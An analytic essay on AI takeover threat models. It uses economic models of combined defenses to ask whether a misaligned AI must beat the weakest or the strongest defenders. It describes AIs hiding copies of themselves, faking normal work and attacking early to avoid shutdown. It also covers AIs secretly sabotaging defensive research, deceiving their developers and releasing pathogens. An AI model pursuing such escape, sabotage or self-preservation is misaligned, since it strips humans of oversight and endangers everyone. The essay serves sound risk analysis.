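# Which Defenders a Misaligned AI Would Have to Beat to Take Over

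## What a takeover requires and how defenses combine

In a hypothetical AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world that humans can no longer reverse. An AI attempting one would need things that many people and organizations guard, some better than others. It could rent computing power from a provider that barely checks who its customers are, and if that provider refused, it could try another. But to disable a major military, it would have to get past that particular military, and another country's careless army would be of little help. The outcome might therefore depend on the worst defenders, on the best, or on one kind early and another later. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how separate people's defenses combine, mostly against floods and in computer networks, and their terms make it easier to state what each of these answers assumes.

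### Misaligned AI and takeover

Takeover scenarios usually start from a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several uses of the word. For takeover debates, it gives a broader definition, under which a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. This would also cover a system that someone built to do harm.

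An AI can be misaligned without being hostile or conscious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can pursue its stated objective and still produce results its designers would reject, because the objective left out something important. Misalignment alone does not endanger civilization, since limited permissions and effective supervision may contain it. The usual argument for expecting worse, set out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI that could disempower humanity would have a reason to do so whatever its final goal. This argument assumes that the AI is able to dominate humanity, and how much ability that would take depends on whom the AI has to beat.

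Writers on the subject, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, use "takeover" to mean total human disempowerment (Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes AIs that wholly disempower the humans trying to control them. "Loss of control" is a looser term. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, uses it for any case where at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. An AI running unnoticed on a rented server would qualify, even if its owners could find it and switch it off a week later. Some definitions of loss of control are stricter and require that no clear path to regaining control remain, according to a report summarized in *All Governances Papers*, the safety lab Apollo Research's list of its publications.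 Takeover, as defined above, requires both that AIs control the world and that humans have no way to regain control.

### The steps that scenarios share

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes in some detail what a takeover would require in practice. It considers AIs that are no smarter than people but can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. The essay estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. To take over, these AIs would have to do roughly the following.

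- Gain footholds. A foothold is initial access to a computer system that opens the way to further access. AIs working for a company might find security holes in its servers and use them to fake normal work while doing something else.
- Make money, for instance by trading in financial markets or through inventions that human allies sell for them.
- Get computing power, by buying or renting hardware on which more copies can run.
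- Survive attempts at shutdown. Karnofsky imagines one or more "AI headquarters," which might officially belong to human allies, sit underground, or have enough weapons that governments would hesitate to attack.
- End the human ability to resist, by building overwhelming military force, by disabling other people's equipment through their computers, or with something like a biological weapon.

The essay recaps an older scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with a vastly superhuman AI instead of a large population of ordinary ones. Both scenarios involve hacking, gaining wealth quickly and developing new weapons.

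Christiano's scenario starts much later, when AI systems already run factories and data centers, write most code, monitor one another and would fight any war. People let them do all this because it was useful, so little is left for the AIs to seize. The other systems deter each one from misbehaving alone, since they would oppose it or alert humans. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or coup, in which every AI behaves while takeover looks impossible, but the deterrent disappears once enough of them expect the rest to join. A war or some other shock could cause that shift. He called his conclusions speculative, plausible at the level of tens of percent.

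The five steps are therefore tasks that need not happen in a fixed order, and an AI may be able to skip some of them. For example, an AI that already operates a data center does not need to break into one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns that some routes bypass individual barriers in its own sequence of failing safeguards, and that one sufficiently effective barrier can stop the whole progression if it acts in time. Different defenders also oppose different tasks, and how much that matters depends on how their efforts combine.

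### Dikes, walls and three ways of combining effort

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they contributed to it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what each member supplies. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules are possible, and illustrated one with a low-lying island named Anarchia. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells the example, in which each inhabitant builds a dike against the rising sea. The whole island floods once the water tops the lowest dike, so everyone has only as much protection as that dike gives, and any extra height on the other dikes is wasted.

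In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems and explained them with a city under attack. The city may have one wall whose strength comes from the combined work of all its builders. It may have one wall of uneven height, which an enemy crosses at the lowest point. Or it may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

Suppose there are n defenders with protection levels d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, and let D stand for the protection that the group as a whole enjoys. The rules are then:

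- total-effort defense: D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, or the same sum divided by n if an average is more convenient;
- weakest-link defense: D = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ), the level of the least protected member;
- best-shot defense: D = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ), the level of the most capable member.

If three defenders have levels of 2, 5 and 9, their total is 16 and their average is about 5.3. Weakest-link defense gives the group a level of 2, while best-shot defense gives it 9, so the same three efforts can leave the group nearly defenseless or very well protected. Adding a fourth defender can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so a growing number of AI companies is bad news under the weakest-link rule and good news under the best-shot rule.

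Many cases fall in between. In a later note, Hirshleifer gave a general formula that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the plain sum, while giving the smallest a weight of 1 and the others 0 produces the weakest link. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the defenders at 2, 5 and 9 would have a joint protection of about 4.2. The weakest defender counts most, but improving either of the others still helps.

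The island example has a flaw that matters for AI. Brooks objected that an owner can build a dike around his whole plot, including the side that faces his neighbor. On a square island split evenly between two owners, his dike would have to be three side-lengths long instead of two. This costs more, but it protects him from flooding if his neighbor is negligent. Defense depends on the weakest link only where water that gets in at one point can reach everyone. In computing, the equivalent of the inner dike is any barrier that keeps an intruder in one organization's systems from moving into another's.

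### Weakest link and weakest target

With the inner dikes in place, a careless owner floods only their own land. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models this situation as the weakest-target game. The attacker always compromises the defender with the lowest protection level, or all of them if several tie for lowest, and leaves everyone else unharmed. In symbols, defender i suffers the loss if and only if dᵢ = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ). There is no joint protection level D. The game is meant to represent attackers who want some machines and do not care whose, such as a spammer looking for computers to send mail from.

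The three defenders, with protection levels of 2, 5 and 9, illustrate the difference. Suppose an attack has strength 4 and succeeds if that exceeds the protection it meets.

| Rule | Protection the attack meets | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort (average) | 5.3 | nobody |
| Weakest link | 2 | all three defenders |
| Best shot | 9 | nobody |
| Weakest target | 2 | only the defender at level 2 |

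Weakest link and weakest target both have a level of 2 but differ in the last column. They also give different results when a defender improves. If the defender at level 2 moves up to 6, the weakest-link level rises to 5, the new minimum, and the attack of strength 4 now fails against everyone. In the weakest-target game, the defender at level 5 becomes the new victim. Grossklags and colleagues assume in their basic version that the attacker can beat the lowest defender, whatever its level. In a second version, the victim's own protection lowers the attacker's chance of success, and if every defender invests fully, no machine is compromised.

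People often use "weakest link" for two different kinds of failure. Grossklags and colleagues cite a security company's chief executive who told the *New York Times* in 2007 that "the Law of the Weakest Link always seems to prevail." People say this about a weak password that lets an intruder into a whole company, which is a true weakest-link failure. They also say it about a poorly maintained home computer that ends up sending spam, which is not one, because the owner's neighbors lose nothing.

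The difference between a weakest-target attack and a weakest-link failure matters when assessing takeover risk. An AI that rents or hijacks machines at a careless provider has carried out a weakest-target attack, which does not immediately harm better-run providers. It becomes a weakest-link failure only if what the AI gained there lets it defeat the others. The weakest-target game cannot settle whether it would, because its attacker seeks only the easiest victims and the game ends there. The claim that a misaligned AI "only needs the weakest link" could mean that it will find an easy victim somewhere or that defeating one easy victim is enough to defeat everyone, and the second claim needs much more evidence.

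### The strongest defender and the two meanings of "best shot"

The opposite view, that an AI must beat the strongest defender before it can take over, corresponds to best-shot defense. If one state or AI company at level 9 can stop or undo a takeover for everyone, humanity's protection is 9, however badly the others perform. The definition of takeover partly supports this view, because an AI has not yet taken over if one remaining defender can reverse its control. But a defender may survive without being able to reverse anything. Varian's highest wall protects the whole city because the whole city is behind it. A country that keeps AI systems out of its own territory while they run everything beyond its borders protects only itself, more like Brooks's owner, whose dike keeps his own land dry while the rest of the island floods.

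The technical literature uses "best shot" to mean nearly the opposite. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one, and list both "weakest link" and "best shot" as keywords. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which two sides divide limited resources among several battlefields, explicitly gives the defender a weakest-link objective and the attacker a best-shot objective, because the attacker's one best effort is enough. Both terms describe the same bad situation for the defender. From here on, "best shot" refers only to defenders, and "best-shot defense" means that the most capable defender protects everyone.

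The survey also models how much a defender must spend when it has to hold every point. The defender has an average budget of X, the attacker has an average budget of Y, and there are n points to guard. When both play optimally, the defender spends the same randomly drawn amount on every point, while the attacker spends everything on one point chosen at random. The chance that the system stays secure is X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise. With three points and equal budgets, the chance is one in six. The defender needs three times the attacker's budget for even odds and fifteen times for a 90 percent chance. Clark and Konrad reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a defender facing many fronts has nothing to gain even if it has an advantage at each. These results assume one defender with one budget. The ratios do not carry over directly to states and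 AI companies, because they decide separately what to spend, and it is a further question which of them has a reason to pay for protection.

Real defenses often mix the rules or switch between them. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of two computers exchanging messages. At first, security depends on the less secure computer, so the problem is weakest-link. Once both are secure enough, an attacker may target the routes between them instead. Messages get through as long as one route survives, so the problem becomes best shot. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a nested version, in which a defender must keep at least one path through a network open, and a path is open only if every node on it holds. A powerful state resisting an AI could be in a similar position. Its survival might be enough to protect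 everyone else, but it could still fall because one of its systems was badly guarded.

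## The argument that one poorly defended target is enough

On the most pessimistic view of which defenders matter, a misaligned AI might defeat everyone by breaching a single badly guarded target. This view extends the idea that one badly guarded system can be enough to bring down a powerful state. An AI can choose where to attack and keep trying until an attack succeeds, and if one success is enough, good defenses elsewhere don't help.

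### The single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) give the most compact version of the argument in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They posted it under those names on an online forum on July 17, 2025, with a link to the Existential Risk Observatory's website. They imagine a world with several powerful AIs that have different owners, and ask whether the AIs that do what their owners intend could stop one that is trying to take over.

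The argument starts from the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each layer of defense has holes, but in different places, so several layers together can stop what any one of them would miss. According to the single domain theorem, the entire defense fails if the attacker can win in just one domain and winning there is sufficient for takeover. The domains include hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and inventing new technology. In one example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It then fires the weapon once and threatens to do so again unless humanity obeys. If that sequence is enough for takeover and nothing interrupts it, even excellent defenses against disinformation or bank fraud would not prevent the takeover.

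Otto and SammyDMartin also estimate whether offense or defense currently has the advantage, in a table they call speculative. They rate biology as strongly favoring offense and computer security as moderately favoring it. They are unsure about mass persuasion but lean toward offense, and they think physical defense depends on the context. They add that defenders have to obey the law while a hostile AI does not.

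The theorem draws on two takeover scenarios. In the slower one, a company deploys an AI that hides its real aims. The AI becomes deeply embedded in the economy, and perhaps in government and the military, and gains control of factories and other physical resources. It waits until then to launch a coordinated attack, which might use biological agents or large robotic forces while also disabling military command.

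The faster scenario is a "blitz" that starts inside the lab, during development or shortly afterward. This AI may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning, so it relies on weaknesses that already exist. It might attack power, finance and communications all at once, or blackmail large numbers of people. Its immediate aim would be chaos, which would help it survive and gather resources.

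Otto and SammyDMartin give three reasons why a misaligned AI might act before it was sure to win, even though a blitz looks like a bad bet and some people argue that the AI would wait. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it within months has little to lose by trying early. It might want something less than world control and cause a crisis while pursuing that. Or it might overestimate its chances.

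### Defending many fronts at once

The theorem leaves open how likely an attacker is to win anywhere. Clark and Konrad addressed this with their 2007 model of a defender who has to hold every front. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the model in full and prove that it has only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon.

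- There are n targets. The attacker and the defender decide at the same time how much to spend on each.
- If the attacker spends a on a target and the defender spends d, the defender holds it with probability d/(a + d). Spending three times as much as the attacker gives a 75 percent chance.
- The defender wins a prize worth V only if every target holds. The attacker wins a prize worth W if at least one target falls.
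- Both sides lose whatever they spend, whatever the outcome.

Suppose first that the defender has a lot at stake, so that V is at least (n − 1)W. Both sides then spread their spending evenly, and the defender outspends the attacker at every target by a ratio of V to W. The defender therefore holds each target with probability p = V/(V + W) and holds all of them with probability pⁿ. After subtracting the cost, the defender's expected payoff is

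pⁿ · V · [1 − n(1 − p)].

The term n(1 − p) is the number of targets the defender should expect to lose. The payoff falls to zero when that number reaches one, because the burden of defending then equals its benefit.

For example, let V be 200 and W be 40. With four targets, the defender spends about 16 on each and has an 83 percent chance of holding each one, but only a 48 percent chance of holding all four. Its expected payoff is about 32. With six targets, it still has an 83 percent chance of holding each one, but its expected payoff is exactly zero.

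A built-in advantage raises the number of targets at which the defender has nothing to gain, but no advantage is large enough to remove that limit. If each dollar spent on defense were as effective as ten spent on attack, the effect would be the same as making the defender's prize ten times larger. With equal prizes, such a defender would hold each target with a probability of 91 percent but would still have nothing to gain once there were 11 targets.

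Beyond that point, the defender sometimes protects nothing. Suppose there are again four targets, with V still at 200 but W raised to 80. If the defender always fought, the attacker would spend more, and the defender would lose money on average. If the defender never fought, the attacker could win by spending almost nothing, so the defender would do better by fighting. In equilibrium, the defender protects all four targets with a probability of 83 percent and none of them with a probability of 17 percent. It never protects only some, because the attacker would take an unprotected one and the defender's spending would be wasted. Overall, the attacker wins about 74 percent of the time.

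Kovenock and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 students at Purdue University, some of whom played these two four-target games for money. The attackers won 51 percent of the time with the smaller prize (the theory implies 52) and 68 percent with the larger one. In the harder game, defenders covered all four targets 84 percent of the time and none of them 12 percent of the time, close to the prediction. More than half the time, however, the attackers went after at most one target instead of spreading their spending evenly, perhaps because they needed only one success.

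*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) compares different versions of the game. In the version where the side that commits more resources to a target always wins it, the attacker's best strategy is to pick at most one target at random and attack it with a random amount of force. The defender's expected payoff is then V − nW as long as that is positive, so it still shrinks with every added target.

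These results explain why a defender with a great deal to protect might rationally protect none of it, but they do not show that the world is in that position. The model assumes that losing one target means losing everything, so the defender gains nothing by holding most of the targets. The single domain theorem depends on the same assumption, which still has to be established.

### One success against several

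The same argument can be made without game theory. Suppose an AI can attack 500 targets, and each has a 99 percent chance of stopping the attack, which is good by most standards. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 99 percent. With only 69 targets, the AI would still have roughly even odds of at least one breach.

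If the AI needs several successes, each additional one lowers its chance of taking over. If it must succeed at five independent tasks and has a 50 percent chance at each, its chance of succeeding at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. The plan will probably fail, even though each task is fifty times as likely to succeed as an attack on one of the 500 targets.

A real takeover attempt could combine the two patterns, since some steps offer many possible targets and others offer only one.

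| What the AI needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One breach among 500 targets, at 1% each | 99% |
| Five successes, at 50% each | 3% |
| Five successes, each from its own pool of 500 targets at 1% | 97% |
| The same, but one of the five steps has a single target at 1% | 1% |

Requiring an AI to succeed at several steps protects people only if at least one step has few substitutes. If the AI has a 1 percent chance against each provider and can try 500 for each thing it needs, it will very likely get everything. But its overall chance falls to about 1 percent if one step depends on a single target.

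These estimates depend heavily on whether the break-ins are independent. If all 500 targets run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that it contains a flaw the AI can use, then either all of them fall or none do, and the chance of a breach is 1 percent instead of 99. But when the AI needs several successes, shared causes improve its chances. An AI good enough at hacking to manage one of five break-ins is probably good enough for some of the others, so the true chance of success could be well above 3 percent.

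Failed attempts may also expose the AI. With a 1 percent success rate, an AI would fail about 99 times on average before its first success. If each failure carries a 1 percent risk that someone discovers the AI and shuts it down, its chance of getting in before it is shut down is about half. Discovery matters more for an AI that has to stay hidden than for an ordinary criminal gang, which can often carry on after a victim notices it.

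### What is sufficient for takeover

The single domain theorem is true almost by definition. If winning in some domain is sufficient for takeover, an AI that wins there takes over. The argument therefore depends on whether such a domain exists, and on whether an AI could win there by beating only a poorly defended target.

An AI may also need to beat a particular target in a domain, not just the weakest one. Even the best hacker in the world might need to get into one particular army's systems, which would mean beating some of the best defenders against hacking. In the weapon example, a computer that can fire a weapon of mass destruction is unlikely to be anyone's least protected machine. The AI also has to escape, persuade someone to copy it, fire the weapon and then get humanity to obey. At even odds for each step, its chance of success would be about 6 percent.

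Breaching a single weak target is not enough in either takeover scenario. In the slow one, the AI has already fooled its developers and gained control of factories before it strikes, and the strike has to disable military command. The blitz does rely on weak targets, but at first it achieves only disorder. The AI would still have to survive the response and build up its strength while people were looking for it.

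Otto and SammyDMartin describe a fictional case in which breaking into easy targets exposes an AI. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety checks, then uses its legitimate access to hide copies of itself in secondary systems. It also exploits minor flaws to gain low-level access to control systems at partner warehouses. A separate organization's security monitoring detects unusual traffic between the warehouses and the AI's main servers, other tools flag its heavy use of computing power, and people isolate the servers in time. The story is meant to illustrate layered defense, so it is not evidence that such monitoring would work.

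Most breaches are not enough for an AI to take over. A stolen password, a hijacked server or a citywide blackout can do serious harm, but none of them gives an AI control that humans cannot reverse. The usual example of a single attack that might be enough is the release of an engineered pathogen. Otto and SammyDMartin think it plausible that an extremely deadly one would be enough.

There is good reason to take this candidate more seriously than the others. A contagious disease spreads without further help from the attacker, so a failure at one careless laboratory or supplier could reach people in every country, including those with strict rules. In Hirshleifer's terms, this is a low-lying island where inner dikes are hard to build. Otto and SammyDMartin list several defenses, including screening DNA orders, early detection, and designing vaccines quickly and manufacturing them locally.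 They are unsure whether detection could keep up with the creation of new pathogens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued that better defensive technology could shift the balance toward defenders even in domains like this one.

Even so, a terrible pandemic would not by itself be a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for separate evidence that a catastrophe would start, that it would spread, that efforts to stop it would fail and that people would not recover. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt. An argument that the disaster would be final has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

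A takeover also requires AIs to end up in control. An AI that depends on human workers for electricity, repairs and new chips would endanger itself by killing or disabling them. It would first need machines that could do this work, so it would have to spend a long time accumulating resources, as in the slow scenario. Releasing the pathogen would then be the last step of a takeover, after the AI had overcome many other obstacles. This argument is less reassuring about a blitz by an AI that miscalculates, which could kill a great many people without leaving any AI in charge.

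### Why most possible attacks never happen

The internet offers a rough test of the idea that attackers need only one way in. Most internet users leave many openings, yet most escape serious harm in any given year. Security textbooks, however, have long advised defenders to assume that an intruder will use any available opening.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by noting that an attacker who targets huge numbers of people faces the sum of their efforts, not the weakest one. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, so an attacker who learned the name would occasionally get into an account. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

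Suppose it costs $1 to find out a person's dog's name, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and the average account yields $2,000. Among a million people, an attacker could rob 100 accounts for a total of $200,000, but would have to spend $1 million to find them because nothing identifies them in advance. The 100 careless people are safe because everyone else's caution makes the search too expensive. In the weakest-target game, by contrast, the attacker can find the least protected defender for free.

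Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* argues that a criminal who wants money has to choose targets, break in, and turn the access into cash, and that each of these tasks is harder than it looks. The average gain over all attempts, including the failures, must also exceed the average cost.

- Choosing targets: if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal has to find some visible trait that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else.
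- Breaking in: some attacks, such as mass emails, cost little more for a million people than for a thousand. Most kinds involve some work on each victim, so their cost rises in step with the number of victims. The cheap mass attacks are also easy to notice, which alerts defenders and attracts competitors.
- Getting paid: banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need people who will accept the money and send it on by a route that cannot be undone. There are far fewer such people than stolen passwords. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

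*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, applies this to attacks that take individual effort, which are profitable only against victims who are worth much more than average. By its figures, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who has to work for each victim will ignore nearly everyone, however careless they are.

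This is a serious objection to any plan that gathers resources from large numbers of weak targets, because many people can be vulnerable without being worth attacking. But the argument depends entirely on the cost of the attacker's effort.

### What cheap AI labor would change

If an AI could find out a dog's name for 10 cents instead of $1, the attack in the example would cost $100,000 and bring in $200,000. The 100 careless users would then be worth robbing, even though their passwords were no weaker than before. AI labor is likely to matter most for this kind of attack, where the obstacle has been the time a person would have to spend on each victim. Herley accepts that his limit on attackers disappears if attacks cost nothing.

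He also argues that there are too few attackers for everyone to face a determined one. Even with two million criminals, his figure of two billion internet users works out to a thousand users per criminal. In Karnofsky's scenario, with several hundred million AI copies, there would be fewer than ten users per copy. More people are online now, but the ratio would still be far below a thousand to one. If most of those copies worked on attacks, people who had been safe because no attacker had time for them would lose that protection.

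An AI with cheap labor would still face obstacles. Its copies run on computers that cost money and could be used for other work. Herley notes that if attacks were free, criminals would use up every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared, and spam would swamp all other traffic. An AI could write to thousands of people to recruit them to move stolen money, but banks could still reverse the transfers. Attacks on millions of people would also be easy to notice.

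Defenders can use the same labor. Kovenock and colleagues point out that in Clark and Konrad's model, a fall in the attacker's costs has the same effect as a larger prize. In the game with prizes of 200 and 40, the defender has a 48 percent chance of holding all four targets. If the attacker's costs fell to a tenth, the defender would give up without a fight 83 percent of the time. If the defender's costs also fell to a tenth, its chance of holding all four targets would return to 48 percent. The outcome depends on whose costs fall faster, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects arguments that AI will favor attackers and arguments that it will favor defenders, without trying to settle the question. The defenders who adopt new tools late are likely to be the ones who were already the weakest.

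A more basic limit of Florêncio and Herley's reply is that it concerns criminals who want money. Herley deliberately sets other motives aside and accepts that defending against every possible attack may be right where security has to be very high. An AI that wanted control of the world might accept an enormous loss on an attack that could deliver it. An ordinary laptop would be no more attractive to such an AI, since breaking into one brings it hardly any closer to takeover. The laptop is worth only the money or computing power it can provide, so the economics of crime still apply to it, at lower prices. But a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens, or a system that controls weapons, is not protected by being unprofitable to attack. Its safety depends on how well its own defenders guard it, and on whether anyone could still contain the damage if they failed.

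## The argument that the best-defended states and labs decide the outcome

A failure at one careless laboratory or data center would leave other defenders in place, and some might undo the damage. On a more hopeful view of takeover, these defenders decide the outcome, because humans could still reverse an AI's gains from weak targets, however large, until it had overcome the strongest defender left.

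### What a surviving defender could do

A survivor could undo an AI's control by destroying the hardware it runs on, cutting off that hardware's electricity, or deploying AI systems good enough to compete with it. Few actors could do any of this on a large scale. A great power could destroy most of the data centers it could locate, and a handful of companies and governments could deploy AI near the frontier.

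The argument gets stronger as more actors are able to reverse a takeover. Suppose there are five such actors, and an AI has an 80 percent chance of beating any one of them. The AI has to beat all five, whereas an AI that attacks 500 weak targets needs only one success. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten actors it would be about 11 percent. But if the AI used a single method that would work against either all ten actors or none, its chance would still be 80 percent.

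An AI could also beat a strong defender without a fight, for example by persuading its leaders that nothing is wrong. The most capable lab is a likely place for a misaligned AI to start. If a company and its government already trust the AI, it works inside their defenses and does not have to break through them. The outcome then depends on the most capable defender that does not rely on the AI.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

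*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In its worse ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and deploys a misaligned AI it believes is safe. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread quietly until almost everyone carries them, then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

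Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then. He left open whether AI will advance that fast, and said his arguments become stronger if progress is slower.

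Buterin supports his case on biology with rough estimates of how much defenses could lower R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. He suggests that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to immune defenses in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

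An engineered disease could be harder to stop. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, Buterin imagined a plague with an R0 of 18 that kills 45 percent of the people it infects. A tenfold reduction would lower its R0 to 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing. Even an 18-fold reduction would only lower it to 1, so each case would still lead to another on average. These defenses would need help from vaccines or quarantines, but they would slow the disease enough to give people time to respond.

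The attack in *AI 2027* also relies on surprise. Standard PCR tests detect only known genetic sequences, so they miss a new virus. Buterin expects environmental sensors that can read unfamiliar sequences to detect a hidden disease before it reaches everyone. He admits that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life," organisms with reversed molecular structures that immune systems might not recognize. But he doubts that either could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

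Buterin aims only for a high probability that the attack would at least partly fail, and does not claim that humans would come through such a war well. The risk of failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, but only because such an AI has something to lose. It would not deter the kind of desperate or overconfident AI that, according to Otto and SammyDMartin, might attempt a blitz.

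### Hacking and persuasion

Air filters and sensors would be of little use if an AI could switch them all off or talk people out of installing them. Buterin therefore sets three preconditions for his defenses.

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot immediately disable the defenses of every other country or city by hacking.
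- Consensus-1 does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

He thinks local control of security could help or hurt, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier or develop some of their own technology.

Buterin expects defenders to win at hacking in the long run. At first, an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would discover many flaws. Once developers have the same tool, they can run it on every program before release and leave attackers little to find. Some bugs would survive because people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, and because companies would skimp on security where it matters least. Buterin thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. His forecast is about the long run, so tests of current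 models against hardened networks cannot settle it.

He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person, could not write secure code, then superintelligence must be far weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. But this assumes that the copies would want to write secure code for humans, and misaligned copies might not want to.

To defend people against persuasion, Buterin proposes giving them an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Anyone facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser almost as capable. He mentions an early example, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone, and thinks a more fragmented internet would also help. Getting everyone to adopt such tools within a few years would be very hard, but if a few decisions matter most, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and certain programmers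 to have them.

### When one domain favors attackers

In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai that resembles the single domain theorem. The objection is that AI will speed up research in every field, and if even one field produces a technology that strongly favors attackers, that alone could destroy or destabilize the world. Buterin replied that one such domain need not be fatal, because domains that favor defense can compensate. Cannons overcame castles, but he thinks it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

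The theorem covers only domains where winning is enough for takeover, so the dispute is about how often a defense in another domain can make up for a loss. An AI might easily design a pathogen but fail to spread it through buildings with clean air. If a weapon kills before anyone can respond, there may be no other defense that can make up for the loss.

Defenders also need time to compensate. Buterin conceded that the transition could be rough even if defenders eventually have the advantage, because a sudden technical jump can break defenses built on old assumptions. How much time defenders get depends partly on how far ahead the leading AI is. He pointed out that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and its followers stays the same, but if progress is faster than exponential, a small lead grows.

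For example, suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each improves at a rate proportional to the square of its current capability. When the follower reaches 10, the leader reaches 110, so a 10 percent lead has become a ratio of 11 to 1. In the worst case Buterin described, one developer makes a single great leap and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. Under those conditions, the second-strongest AI might be unable to protect anyone.

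### Who would build the defenses

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with his own comments. He agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack, including biological weapons, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. He pictured a 2028 in which the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors, and misaligned AIs produce nearly all the new technology.

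Buterin's defenses would have to come from those same AIs. A forum member called abramdemski argued that if the best systems were allied and one invention would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or deliver a poor version to the people who asked for it.

Tom Davidson thought humans might catch such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that nobody would agree on whether the gaps were suspicious. Lukas Finnveden argued that pressure from the company's whole staff would still have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders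 who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees. Davidson thought it unlikely that a company would make the effort to compare lists in this way.

They also disagreed about how close a rival would have to be to the leading AI. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AIs six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson considered a six-month lag acceptable because factories, robots and other physical infrastructure take years to build. Both could be right, depending on the attack. A six-month lag matters less if the leading AI needs its own industry before it can strike, and much more if it can sabotage its rivals through software or politics in the meantime.

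More developers would not necessarily help. Abramdemski noted that even hundreds or thousands of leading companies, instead of three to five, would probably train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Suppose each of five companies has a 30 percent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent if their outcomes are independent, but 30 percent if the same flaw in a shared method decides all five.

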